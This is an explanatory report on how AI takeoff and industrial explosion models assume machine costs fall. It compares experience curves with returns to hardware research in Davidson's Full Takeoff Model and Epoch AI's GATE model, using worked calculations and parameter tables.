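# Learning-rate assumptions in AI takeoff and industrial explosion models

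## What the models forecast and how a cost can fall

AI takeoff models and industrial explosion models estimate how fast the world would change once machines can do work that now needs people. Takeoff models cover AI itself, particularly how long it would take to get from useful but limited systems to fully capable ones. Industrial explosion models cover how quickly robots and automated factories could multiply by building more robots and factories. In both, growth depends on what machines cost and speeds up if prices fall along the way. Modellers have made very different assumptions about why prices fall and how far.

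### Two kinds of forecast

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), measured takeoff speed as the number of years from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. In Davidson's simulations, the median gap was about three years, and the range was from under a year to more than a decade.

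The calculation resembles a journey time, distance divided by speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" that developers need to train the more capable AI, where effective compute means the amount of computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is plausible. The speed comes from a product of three terms:

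effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and FLOP per dollar is the number of operations that a dollar of AI hardware buys. Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add. A factor of 10,000 is a little over thirteen doublings, and each doubling of FLOP per dollar gives developers one of them without more spending.

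The research organisation Epoch AI built a broader model, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. In this model, investment buys computation, computation automates tasks, automation raises world output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. *GATE* projects output, consumption and investment over time. Epoch AI cautions in the documentation that these forecasts are conditional on the user's assumptions and do not represent its own view of the future.

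On the physical side, Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought labels a rough note, examines the feedback loop that begins once robots can do every job involved in making robots. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) examines the same feedback loop across all physical output. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots would at first double in number in about a year. Binder also estimates about a year, but for the output of a fully automated economy concentrated on making machinery, materials and factories. Starting from today's economy, he expects overall production to take several years to double after AGI arrives. Physical output now doubles every few decades.

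A doubling time is the time a quantity, such as the stock of robots, takes to double at its current growth rate. If the quantity grows at a continuously compounded rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.69 / g. A quantity growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 69% a year doubles in about one year.

### Why the price of machines matters

Chips are the simpler case. The *GATE* paper uses as its benchmark an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used to train AI, priced at about $30,000. Running all year, the chip performs roughly 3 × 10^22 operations, or about 10^18 per dollar of the purchase price. If an equally fast chip cost half as much, $1 billion of chips would perform 2 × 10^27 operations a year instead of 10^27.

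Forethought's rule of thumb for a factory's doubling time is the value of its capital divided by the value of the new capital it produces each year. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion worth of machinery a year doubles in one year, and one that makes half as much takes two. (The note's appendix inverts the ratio, but its worked figures use this version.) The rule ignores anything the new machines make in the meantime. If each machine started work as soon as it was built, and nothing wore out, the first factory would double in about eight months. Estimates from different authors can therefore differ by that much just because they calculate doubling time differently.

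If engineers find a way to make the same machines with half the effort, the factory's existing equipment produces twice as many machines in the same hours, so its growth rate doubles and its doubling time halves. An assumption of falling costs therefore turns steady exponential growth into accelerating growth. If costs don't fall, the stock of machines still grows exponentially, but at a constant rate.

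The link is only that strong if everything the factory needs gets cheaper. Suppose robots make up half the cost of new capacity and buildings the other half. Halving the price of robots alone then cuts the total by a quarter and raises growth by a third. Forethought acknowledges that a type of capital whose cost falls slowly could hold back the rest. This matters because Binder finds that robots and computer chips would be a small fraction of an automated economy's output, and that even a tenfold rise in their cost would not slow growth significantly. If he is right, growth depends most on the price of ordinary machinery and structures, and a steep fall in the price of humanoid robots would raise growth less than it might seem.

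Robot prices affect how soon people find it worthwhile to build robots. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of work around the clock. At $100,000, it would take about twenty weeks.

### The experience curve

Modellers who expect machines to get cheaper need a rule for how much cheaper, and when. The oldest such rule comes from aircraft manufacturing, where Wright observed in 1936 that unit cost fell in a regular way as a plane maker's total output grew. The relation now goes by the names Wright's law and the experience curve:

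cost = c0 × (X / X0)^(−b)

Here X is cumulative output, meaning every unit made to date, c0 is the unit cost when cumulative output was X0, and b is the learning exponent. A plant that makes more units per day may save money through scale, but Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017) point out in *Wright meets Markowitz* that such savings depend on the current rate of production, whereas the experience curve depends on cumulative output.

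When X doubles from X0 to 2X0, cost falls to 2^(−b) of its former level. The learning rate is the percentage fall, 1 − 2^(−b). After n doublings, cost is 2^(−bn) of its starting level, so it halves after 1/b doublings. Engineers sometimes quote the "progress ratio", the share of cost that remains after one doubling, so an "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20%. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives a 20% learning rate for Wright's aircraft, which corresponds to b of about 0.32.

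The table converts between different ways of stating the same assumption. The last column applies each to a robot that initially costs $100,000.

| Learning exponent b | Learning rate | Doublings to halve cost | Growth in cumulative output that halves cost | Price after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 5 | 32-fold | $25,000 |
| 1/3 | 21% | 3 | 8-fold | $9,900 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 2 | 4-fold | $3,100 |
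| 1 | 50% | 1 | 2-fold | about $100 |

Papers state their learning assumptions in different units, so comparing them requires conversion. Forethought assumes that robot costs halve with every one to five doublings of cumulative production, which is equivalent to a learning rate between 50% and 13%. After ten doublings, costs at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of about 250. Nearly all the learning rates that Way and colleagues cite from an older survey lie between 5% and 40%, and minerals and fossil fuels mostly show no long-run decline in cost.

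Nobody could sell a humanoid robot for $100, the price in the bottom-right cell, because its motors, batteries, sensors and metal body would cost more than that. The formula has no price floor, so it keeps halving the price as long as output keeps doubling. If raw material prices stay constant, materials become a growing share of the cost and the curve must eventually flatten.

Forethought puts the production cost of a humanoid robot today at $100,000, a round number in the middle of a wide range, and reports that manufacturers have built fewer than 100,000 of them. If we start from that cost and a cumulative output of 100,000, with b = 1/3, the next 100,000 robots bring the cost down to about $79,000. The cost falls to $63,000 at a cumulative output of 400,000 and to $50,000 at 800,000, after three doublings.

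How long that takes depends entirely on the rate of production. If factories make a constant 100,000 robots a year, the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four, so the price takes seven years to halve. If they start at 100,000 and double their yearly output every year, the price halves in three years at the same learning rate. A fast-growing industry therefore appears to learn quickly even when its exponent is ordinary. An experience curve also has large effects in a model of explosive growth, because faster growth makes the doublings happen sooner, which lowers costs and speeds up growth further.

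The forecast also depends heavily on the experience base, meaning the class of goods counted and their cumulative output at the start. Humanoids share parts and know-how with industrial robot arms and cars, so an analyst might reasonably argue that the industry already has the experience of a million similar machines. From that base, the same 700,000 extra robots amount to less than one doubling, and the price falls only to about $84,000. A smaller base makes the forecast price of a new product fall faster, because the first few doublings require few units. Robots call for further caution because, according to the energy-modelling paper, the curve holds only for technologies already on the market, and costs may even rise before then.

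### Returns to hardware research

Chip designs improve because companies pay engineers to improve them, and the takeoff models describe this with a second rule. Returns to hardware research, written r, is the number of times chip performance per dollar doubles for each doubling of research input. With H for FLOP per dollar and R for research input,

H = H0 × (R / R0)^r

If r is 1, doubling research doubles what a dollar buys. If r is 5, close to the value that Davidson fits to past data, doubling research multiplies what a dollar buys by 32.

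Epoch AI calculates r from two exponents in its GATE model. The growth rate of hardware efficiency in GATE is proportional to H^(−φ) × I^λ, where H is hardware efficiency and I is yearly research spending. The exponent λ reflects crowding, so when it is below 1, doubling spending less than doubles the growth rate because research teams get in one another's way. The exponent φ reflects ideas becoming harder to find, so that each improvement makes the next one more expensive. If spending grows at a steady rate, hardware efficiency can grow steadily only if the rise in spending offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This requires φ times the growth rate of hardware efficiency to equal λ times the growth rate of spending. Hardware efficiency therefore grows λ/φ times as fast as spending, and this ratio is r.

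Davidson's research input is cumulative spending, not yearly spending, so r refers to a doubling of all research spending to date. If an industry has spent $2 trillion on research over its history and now spends $100 billion a year, doubling the annual budget leaves cumulative spending at $2.2 trillion after a year instead of $2.1 trillion, which is far short of a doubling.

Cumulative research and cumulative output can also double independently. Suppose a chip maker has sold one million chips and spent $10 billion on research since its founding. If it spends another $10 billion on research in a year when it makes no chips, the research rule with r = 5 predicts that its next chip will offer 32 times the FLOP per dollar. An experience curve predicts no improvement, because cumulative output has not grown. If the company instead does no research and makes a million more chips to the old design,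 the research rule predicts no improvement, while the experience curve with b = 1/3 predicts a price 21% lower, which is 26% more FLOP per dollar.

The two formulas have the same shape, so r is easy to mistake for a learning exponent. An r of 5 read that way would imply a learning rate of 97%, far outside the usual range for manufactured goods. This mistake appears in Forethought's table of how often production must double to halve cost, which lists Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, at 0.2 doublings. That figure is one divided by five, but the economists behind it had measured progress against research effort, not production.

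For much of industrial history the confusion would have done little harm, since research budgets and production tended to rise together. The energy-modelling paper argues that a curve based on output alone keeps its predictive power while the two are strongly correlated, but that analysts should model them separately once they diverge. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) adds that scale, input prices and patents also affect cost, and cites work that found large improvements in technologies with little accumulated production. Lower costs can also increase production, since a cheaper product sells more.

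Advanced AI could well break the correlation between research effort and output. Forethought expects AI to automate cognitive work before physical work, which would multiply research effort while factories kept expanding at roughly their old pace. An output-based rule would then understate the fall in costs. Conversely, if an economy of robots only copied existing designs and nobody invented anything, a research-based rule would predict no fall in cost, however much the robots produced.

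### The rule in each model

Four models cover these possibilities. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's 2023 simulation, FLOP per dollar rises with cumulative research spending, regardless of how many chips have been made. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the public version, where users can enter their own parameters. In GATE, research spending also improves chips, but the gains shrink as chips approach a physical maximum. GATE adds an adjustment cost, an extra cost per unit when capacity expands quickly, so a rush to build makes chips more expensive even while research is making them better. Forethought's 2025 note uses cumulative output: robots get cheaper as more of them are made, and the growth rate doubles each time their cost halves. Binder's 2026 input-output analysis has no cost decline. This fixed-technology model holds the production methods of 402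 American industries as they were in 2017 and finds the fastest growth they allow if the economy reinvests its output in capacity. His more technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, describes this as "full automation, but no other technological improvement", and he considers it conservative, partly because it leaves out savings from larger production volumes.

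## Chip costs that fall with research spending: the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built his model as an extension of Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double about every 2.5 years regardless of research spending, whereas Davidson made the pace depend on it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post that accompanied a draft of the report, he counts this as one of his two major changes to Cotra's approach. The other is having AI take over some research tasks well before it can do all of them. Chip progress then becomes a feedback loop in which better chips help developers train more capable AI, which speeds up the research that improves chips.

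The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the project's website sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute. The output of hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, and r, the return to hardware research, determines by how much.

Davidson treats dollars spent on chips as the number of chips and FLOP per dollar as the performance of each chip, so new factories produce more chips, but not better or cheaper ones. He also ignores the possibility that a surge in demand raises chip prices.

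### Fitting the return to research

Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. For spending, he uses inflation-adjusted semiconductor research budgets from the dataset Bloom and colleagues assembled to study whether ideas are getting harder to find. He extends the series beyond 2015 at its recent growth rate. His full *Takeoff speeds report* contains four fits, all using continuously compounded growth rates.

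| Period | Fitted r | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Growth in cumulative research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, graphics processors only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Developers train most AI systems on graphics processors (GPUs). Davidson's best guess is the GPU figure of 5.2, which he rounds to five in the published summary. He thinks the true value could be higher if returns recover towards their long-run level, or lower if returns are now worse than they were between 2008 and 2018.

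The first three rows rest on FLOP per dollar in only three years (1970, 2008 and 2018), which Davidson read off an appendix to Bio Anchors. A constant r doesn't fit the whole period. Growth in FLOP per dollar fell from 61% a year before 2008 to 23% a year after. If r had stayed at 7.1, the slower growth in research spending would have cut it only to about 38%. Slower spending growth therefore explains about 60% of the slowdown, and the rest looks like a fall in r.

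The GPU row draws on Epoch AI's data on the prices and performance of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used and 2.95 years for the best GPU in each month. Dividing the annual growth rate implied by each doubling time by the same 5.4% growth in research spending gives an r of 6.2 for the machine-learning GPUs and 4.4 for the best GPU in each month. Epoch AI suspects that the machine-learning trend is faster partly because laboratories chose better chips over time. It considers doubling times below two or above three years implausible, which corresponds to an r between about 4.3 and 6.4.

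All these figures use peak speed, the number of operations a chip could perform each second if nothing held it up. In real workloads, chips often wait for data. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design that gives memory-intensive work to one set of GPUs and calculation-intensive work to another, so both spend less time idle. This gives customers more useful computation without changing peak FLOP per dollar, so a trend in peak performance can understate recent progress.

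The measure of research spending is at least as debatable. Davidson counts all semiconductor research, about $80 billion in 2022. He acknowledges that the category could be broader, because chips depend on advances in materials and electronics, or narrower, covering only AI chip design. If cumulative spending on AI chip design had grown by 10% a year instead of 5.4%, the same 28% growth in FLOP per dollar would imply an r of 2.8. As with the choice of experience base for robots, a narrower category grows faster, so each doubling accounts for a smaller improvement. The forecast stays the same only if the analyst also uses the narrower category to project future spending.

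Another reason for caution about r is that it includes the effect of whatever manufacturers learned from making more chips. Chip output grew throughout the period used for the fits, and Davidson attributes every gain in FLOP per dollar to research.

### Discounts for harder research

With r at 5.2, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes only about 14% more research than the one before, a factor of 2^(1/r). Davidson also has r shrink towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches a physical limit, so later doublings take much more research. He didn't study how close current chip technology is to its limits, and he notes that progress could speed up with a new kind of technology.

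However, he doesn't reduce the starting value of r, although he does for software. Past data suggested a software return of 2.5, which he halved to 1.25 because researchers had measured progress on a well-defined image-recognition task, and progress towards general AI might be slower. Hardware progress can be measured more directly, since an operation counts the same whatever the chip is computing.

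### Why faster spending takes years to matter

Davidson expects investors, companies and governments to "wake up" at some point to AI's economic potential. In the simulations, this happens when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Spending on chip research then grows by 17% a year, up from 4% or 5%.

Davidson bases the 17% on loose historical comparisons. US defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Between 2016 and 2021, research budgets grew by 19% a year at Nvidia, 17% at ASML, which makes the lithography machines that chip factories use, and only 4% to 5% at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chip manufacturer. Davidson would be surprised by anything below 8% or above 35%, and he calls the investment estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

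Multiplying 17% by an r of five gives 85% annual growth in FLOP per dollar, or a doubling every 0.8 years. But r applies to cumulative spending, which responds slowly to changes in the annual budget. In the earlier example of an industry with $2 trillion of past research and a $100 billion annual budget, cumulative spending is growing by 5% a year. If the annual budget begins to grow by 17% a year and r stays at five, progress speeds up as follows.

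| Years after wake-up | Growth in cumulative spending | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 8.4% | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 11.8% | 1.2 years |
| 20 | 15.7% | 0.9 years |
| Eventual limit | 17% | 0.8 years |

In Davidson's own calculation, cumulative spending growth passes 10% after about eight years, which is consistent with these figures. He summarises the result as an initial doubling time of about three years that gradually shortens.

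In this example, FLOP per dollar rises about 67-fold over ten years. It would have risen 12-fold if research budgets had kept growing by 5%, and almost 5,000-fold if the 0.8-year doubling had started immediately. Multiplying r by the new growth rate of annual spending without including the lag would therefore overstate a decade of chip progress by a factor of more than 70. Over three years, the extra spending raises FLOP per dollar only 2.4-fold, compared with 2.1-fold without it.

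If the industry doubled its annual budget from $100 billion to $200 billion overnight, cumulative spending would immediately grow 10% a year instead of 5%, and FLOP per dollar would double every 1.4 years. Reaching that pace would take more than seven years if the budget grew 17% a year. Davidson considers a quick rise of more than twofold plausible and says his forecast "feels a little slow" for that reason. He also doubts that the field could use so much money productively. New hardware researchers may need years before they can contribute to the most advanced work, so the quality-adjusted research effort would rise by less than the budget.

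Before wake-up, the same arithmetic slows chip progress. Research budgets once grew by about 10% a year and more recently by 4% or 5%, so growth in cumulative spending keeps falling towards the lower rate. Davidson's model therefore implied that FLOP per dollar would improve more slowly in the 2020s than in his historical averages.

### Crowding, shipping delays and the spending cap

Davidson allows for crowding among research teams, which economists call "stepping on toes", by raising each year's research input to a power λ below one before adding it to the running total. If λ is 0.5, doubling the budget increases that year's effective input by only 41%.

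Past growth determines only the product of r and λ. If λ is 0.5, r has to be about 10 to match the same history that gives an r of 5 without crowding. Forecasts of steady growth are the same in both cases, but the lower λ slows the response to a change in spending. In the example above, the adjustment takes twice as long, so FLOP per dollar reaches its 1.2-year doubling time after 20 years instead of 10. The sudden doubling of budgets also shortens the doubling time less, to about 2 years instead of 1.4.

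A better chip design helps only once factories have made the chip in quantity, whereas developers can install an improved algorithm on every machine they already own. The model's default is a one-year delay between design and production, which averages over improvements that need new factories and those that don't. The slow setting is 2.5 years, roughly the time it takes to build a factory, and the fast setting has no delay.

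Better chips also take time to produce. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips equals two years of output, no chips wear out, and a new design doubles the performance of each chip. After factories have made the new design for a year, the stock can perform a third more computation than if they had kept making the old one. Including the one-year delay, this gain arrives two years after engineers finish the design.

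Davidson also caps world spending on hardware research, at 3% of world output in the full report and 1% in the published summary. The 3% cap was about $2.5 trillion when he wrote, more than the world spent on all research. If hardware research spending starts at $70 billion and grows 17% a year while the world economy stays the same size, it reaches the 1% cap in about 15 years and the 3% cap in about 21. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grew by 3% a year and r were still five, FLOP per dollar would eventually double every 4.6 years, more slowly than before wake-up.

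### When AI does the chip research

Human spending alone can't produce an explosion in chip performance under these assumptions, because FLOP per dollar never doubles faster than every 0.8 years. AI researchers can. In a simplified version of the model, annual input to hardware research is

research input = K^α × L^((1−α)(1−f)) × C^((1−α)f)

where K is physical capital such as laboratory equipment, L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of cognitive research tasks that AI performs. Davidson sets α, the share of the work that depends on physical capital, at 0.3. Growth rates add in proportion to the exponents, so AI contributes 0.7 × f × the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows by 100% a year and AI does a quarter of the cognitive tasks, that contribution is 17.5%, slightly more than the 17% he expects from human spending.

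The formula lets plentiful AI labour make up for scarce human labour quite easily. In the full simulation, the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest, which pushes the crossover above a quarter. Equipment remains a constraint even after AI has automated all cognitive work. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI researchers with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold, compared with a sixfold increase in world output from unlimited AI workers across the economy.

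Once AI does all the cognitive work, the loop accelerates if (1 − α) × r is greater than one. Suppose cumulative research doubles. FLOP per dollar rises by a factor of 2^r, so the same chip spending runs 2^r times as much AI labour, and research input rises by a factor of 2^(0.7r). The next doubling needs twice as much input as the last. If r is five, input has risen about 11-fold, so the next doubling takes less than a fifth as long. The loop would keep accelerating until r fell to about 1.4, far below any of the historical fits.

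That calculation assumes that new designs replace the existing stock of chips immediately. Davidson expects manufacturing delays to slow the loop considerably, so he thinks it matters less whether hardware progress could accelerate without limit than whether software progress could.

The doubling times below are medians from the Monte Carlo analysis, which ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameter values. The final column gives the growth in cumulative research input that would produce each doubling time if r were five.

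| Years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time of software | Implied growth in cumulative hardware research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 4.5% |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 5% |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 12% |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 46% |

Five years before full automation, chip progress is still close to its recent pace. It speeds up in the last two years, when research input grows 46% a year, far more than the 17% that human budgets provide. If r has fallen by then because chips are nearing physical limits, research input must be growing even faster. Davidson takes the median for each quantity separately, so a whole row may not match any single simulation. He also leaves out delays in deploying AI, which probably makes the final acceleration too steep.

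### Why the hardware return ranks low

To find out which assumptions matter most for takeoff speed, Davidson moved each parameter from a conservative value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. He ranked seven as most important, in this order:

1. the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks;
2. the effective FLOP gap, meaning how much more compute that AI needs than AI that can do 20% of tasks;
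3. the penalty for doing research in parallel;
4. the return to software research;
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy;
6. how much the remaining human tasks hold back research;
7. how far developers can compensate for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer.

The return to hardware research, r, isn't on the list. This is surprising because chips in the model improve as fast as the doubling times above suggest, and r is the only link between research and chip performance.

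One possible explanation is that cheaper computation contributes only a small part of the growth in effective compute. A slide presentation about the report, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimates that effective compute in the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year over the previous decade. Higher spending contributed 0.5 orders of magnitude, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computation 0.1. For the takeoff period, the presentation estimates 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, with 0.3 from spending, 0.8 from algorithms and 0.2 from cheaper computation. At that rate, crossing a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude takes 2.7 years.

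A rough calculation can test this explanation by scaling the hardware or software contribution in proportion to its research return, leaving the other contributions unchanged, and dividing the gap by the total speed.

| Assumption changed | Range | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|
| Return to hardware research | 4.3 to 7.1, the spread of the historical fits | 2.8 to 2.5 years |
| Return to hardware research | 3.3 to 21, as wide in proportion as Davidson's software range | 2.9 to 1.8 years |
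| Return to software research | 0.8 to 5, Davidson's range in the simulations | 3.5 to 0.9 years |
| Effective FLOP gap | 1 to 8 orders of magnitude | 0.8 to 6.2 years |

Varying the hardware return across the historical fits changes takeoff by about a quarter of a year. With a range as wide as the one for software, it would change takeoff by about a year, still much less than the 2.5 years for software. The hardware return therefore ranks low partly because cheaper chips contribute little and partly because better data narrows its plausible range. Researchers have decades of chip prices, while the software return comes from a few benchmarks and an uncertain estimate of spending.

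The software return can also change the character of takeoff, because its range includes the critical value of one. Above that value, AI that improves its own software can accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. Below it, each software doubling takes longer than the last unless the supply of computation grows. Davidson's best guess of 1.25 is close to the critical value. For hardware, every historical fit is at least three times the critical value of 1.4, so the choice of fit affects the strength of the loop but doesn't take it below the critical value.

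The slides attribute only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year to cheaper chips, while a doubling time of 0.3 years is a full order of magnitude a year. The shipping delay probably accounts for most of the difference. Designs from the final year have barely reached factories by the time AI can automate everything, so the chips that train it mostly reflect progress from a year or more earlier. Two years before full automation, FLOP per dollar is doubling every 1.2 years, or 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, close to the slides' figure. The later speedup matters more for how quickly AI multiplies after full automation.

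In the fastest scenarios, developers hardly need better chips because they can devote a larger share of the world's existing chips to one training run. Davidson expects that share to roughly triple each year after wake-up until it reaches about 10% of the world's computing capacity, which he estimates leaves room for one or two orders of magnitude of growth from 2030. If the gap is only that wide, developers could cross most of it this way before chip designers finished the next generation. He says this growth in share plays a central part in takeoffs that last less than a year.

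The rough calculation omits an important feedback loop. Better chips allow larger training runs, which automate more research, which then improves both software and chips. A higher hardware return would therefore speed up takeoff by more than the table suggests, as would a higher software return. The choice of parameters also hides some of the influence of hardware, because the penalty for parallel research, third on the list, slows chip progress as well as software progress. Past data constrain only the product of r and λ, so changing λ while holding r fixed also changes the hardware return that the model implies for the past.

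Epoch AI, which programmed the model and ran the simulations, calls the sensitivity analysis behind the parameter ranking "superficial." Testing one parameter at a time can't reveal parameters that matter only in combination, such as a long shipping delay with a very large FLOP gap. Small differences in takeoff time also mean little, because the project's website reports a median of 3.6 years and the published summary reports 2.9. That difference is larger than the effect of moving r across the historical fits in the rough calculation.

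The ranking also depends on how long takeoff lasts. In the earlier example, where research budgets grow by 17% a year, three years of progress multiply FLOP per dollar by 2.2 if r is 4.3 and by 3.6 if r is 7.1. Ten years multiply it by 37 and about 390, respectively. A tenth of Davidson's simulations have takeoffs longer than 12.5 years, which is long enough for both the return to hardware research and the date at which chips begin to run into physical limits to make a large difference.

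## Research limits and the cost of building fast: GATE

Davidson's model lets chip factories expand without raising the price of a chip. Epoch AI added a penalty for rapid expansion to GATE and put a firm upper limit on how good chips can become. The cost of computing power in GATE is the product of two terms:

cost of one operation per year = (1 / H) × expansion penalty

In GATE, the cost of chips depends on H, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a year that a dollar of hardware can perform, and on a penalty for building quickly. Research raises H, which lowers the cost. The penalty is close to one when the world adds chips slowly and rises as it adds them faster. Neither term includes cumulative output, so GATE has no experience curve, which would make chips cheaper as factories produced more of them.

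In GATE, an imaginary planner divides world output each year among household consumption, new chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner chooses the plan that gives the average household the most welfare over the long run, so the cost settings affect both what a dollar buys and how the planner divides spending. *GATE* gives the following defaults and ranges.

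| Setting | What it controls | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Hardware growth per 1% of steady growth in research spending | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 |
| λ | How much extra research spending speeds up progress | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 |
| φ | How quickly further improvements become harder | 0.0769 | 0.01 to 1 |
| Maximum H | The best chips physics allows, in operations per year per dollar | 10^23 | 10^21 to 10^25 |
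| χ | How steeply the chip penalty rises | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| a_Q | Years needed for a normal expansion of chip capacity | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| a_K | The same for ordinary capital | 1 | 0.5 to 2 |

### How research spending improves chips

Before any allowance for physical limits, hardware efficiency grows at the rate

g_H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is yearly research spending and θ is a scaling constant. Epoch AI sets θ so that H starts out growing by 27.5% a year, a doubling every 2.5 years, which matches the recent record for graphics processors.

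If research spending grows at a steady rate, hardware efficiency eventually grows r = λ / φ times as fast. With an r of 5.2, spending growth of 5% a year eventually produces hardware efficiency growth of 26% a year.

The default of 5.2 is Davidson's fit to graphics processors. The default for λ, which governs chip progress in GATE, has a weaker basis. Epoch AI started from a value of 0.4 for research labour on Stockfish, a chess program, because Stockfish had by far the best data. It then multiplied this by 0.35 as a rough adjustment for price effects, since a 1% rise in spending buys less than 1% more research.

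With λ at 0.14, a sudden rise in spending speeds up hardware progress very little. Doubling the research budget speeds it up by 10%, and a tenfold increase by 38%. Epoch AI puts current hardware research at $100 billion a year. If the planner raised that to $22 trillion, a fifth of world output, FLOP per dollar would double every 1.2 years instead of every 2.5. In Davidson's model without crowding, doubling the budget doubles the pace of progress immediately.

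The $100 billion is a rough estimate. Epoch AI took Intel's 2022 research budget of $17.5 billion as the largest and assumed that the second-largest company spends half as much, the third-largest one-third as much, and so on down to the hundredth. It allows for a tenfold error in either direction. Because λ is so low, such an error has a limited effect. If the industry actually spends only $10 billion, any later budget would produce progress about 38% faster than GATE predicts.

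### A return of 5.2 or 1.8

The default values in the *GATE* paper are inconsistent. Dividing λ = 0.14 by φ = 0.0769 gives r = 1.8, not 5.2. This is because *GATE* derives φ from the Stockfish λ of 0.4, before the price adjustment, but uses the adjusted value of 0.14 in the growth equation. That would be reasonable if 5.2 measured the return to research labour, but Davidson fitted it to research spending. Epoch AI's later documentation lists r = 5.2 and λ = 0.14 directly, which implies a φ of about 0.027.

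With an r of 1.8, research spending would have to grow by 15% a year to keep chips improving at today's rate of 27.5%. With an r of 5.2, it would have to grow by only 5.3%, which is close to its historical rate, so the documentation's version fits the past much better.

The two versions take a long time to diverge. The table shows the doubling time of FLOP per dollar if research spending grows by 17% a year, the rate Davidson expects once the world recognizes AI's potential. The table leaves out the physical limit.

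| Years of 17% spending growth | Doubling time if r is 5.2 | Doubling time if r is 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 20 | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |
| Eventual limit | 0.8 years | 2.2 years |

After ten years, chips are 20 times better in the first case and 16 times better in the second. After twenty years, they are about 630 and 280 times better. In Davidson's model, the same spending growth with an r of five brought the doubling time down to 1.2 years within a decade. His eventual rate is almost the same as GATE's with an r of 5.2, so most of the difference comes from λ, which determines how soon the industry approaches that rate. Modellers who agree on r can therefore still disagree about chip prices for decades.

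### The ceiling on chip performance

GATE multiplies the growth rate by a second term, which shrinks as chips approach their physical maximum:

Λ = (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

H_0 is the starting efficiency of 10^18 operations per year per dollar, so Λ is the share of the possible improvement, counted in factors of ten, that engineers haven't yet made. It starts at one and falls to zero at the maximum efficiency. The default maximum is 10^23, five factors of ten above the start. Once chips are 100 times more efficient than today's, three of the five factors remain and progress is 60% as fast as it would otherwise be.

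In GATE, the ceiling on FLOP per dollar slows progress from the start. If research spending rose just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, FLOP per dollar would take 21 years to improve 300-fold without a ceiling and 29 years with one. A second 300-fold improvement would bring it to the ceiling, which it would approach but never reach.

Epoch AI estimates the maximum computation per dollar from energy use. It takes an earlier estimate that the best possible conventional chip could perform about 5 × 10^15 low-precision (4-bit) operations per joule. It assumes that electricity gets ten times cheaper, falling to one cent per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules. Multiplying the two gives roughly 10^24 operations per dollar, or 10^23 per dollar per year if the hardware lasts ten years.

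The paper also converts the energy figure to 16-bit precision, which lowers it to 3 × 10^14, but then uses the 4-bit figure in the multiplication. The 16-bit figure would put the ceiling at about 10^22. Epoch AI's range extends a factor of 100 above and below the default, which easily covers the error. Epoch AI also warns that some other bottleneck could stop progress before chips reach the energy limit.

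The choice of maximum matters more as chips improve. When chips are 100 times better than today's and underlying growth is still 27.5%, FLOP per dollar doubles every 7.6 years if the maximum is 10^21, every 4.2 years if it is 10^23, and every 3.5 years if it is 10^25.

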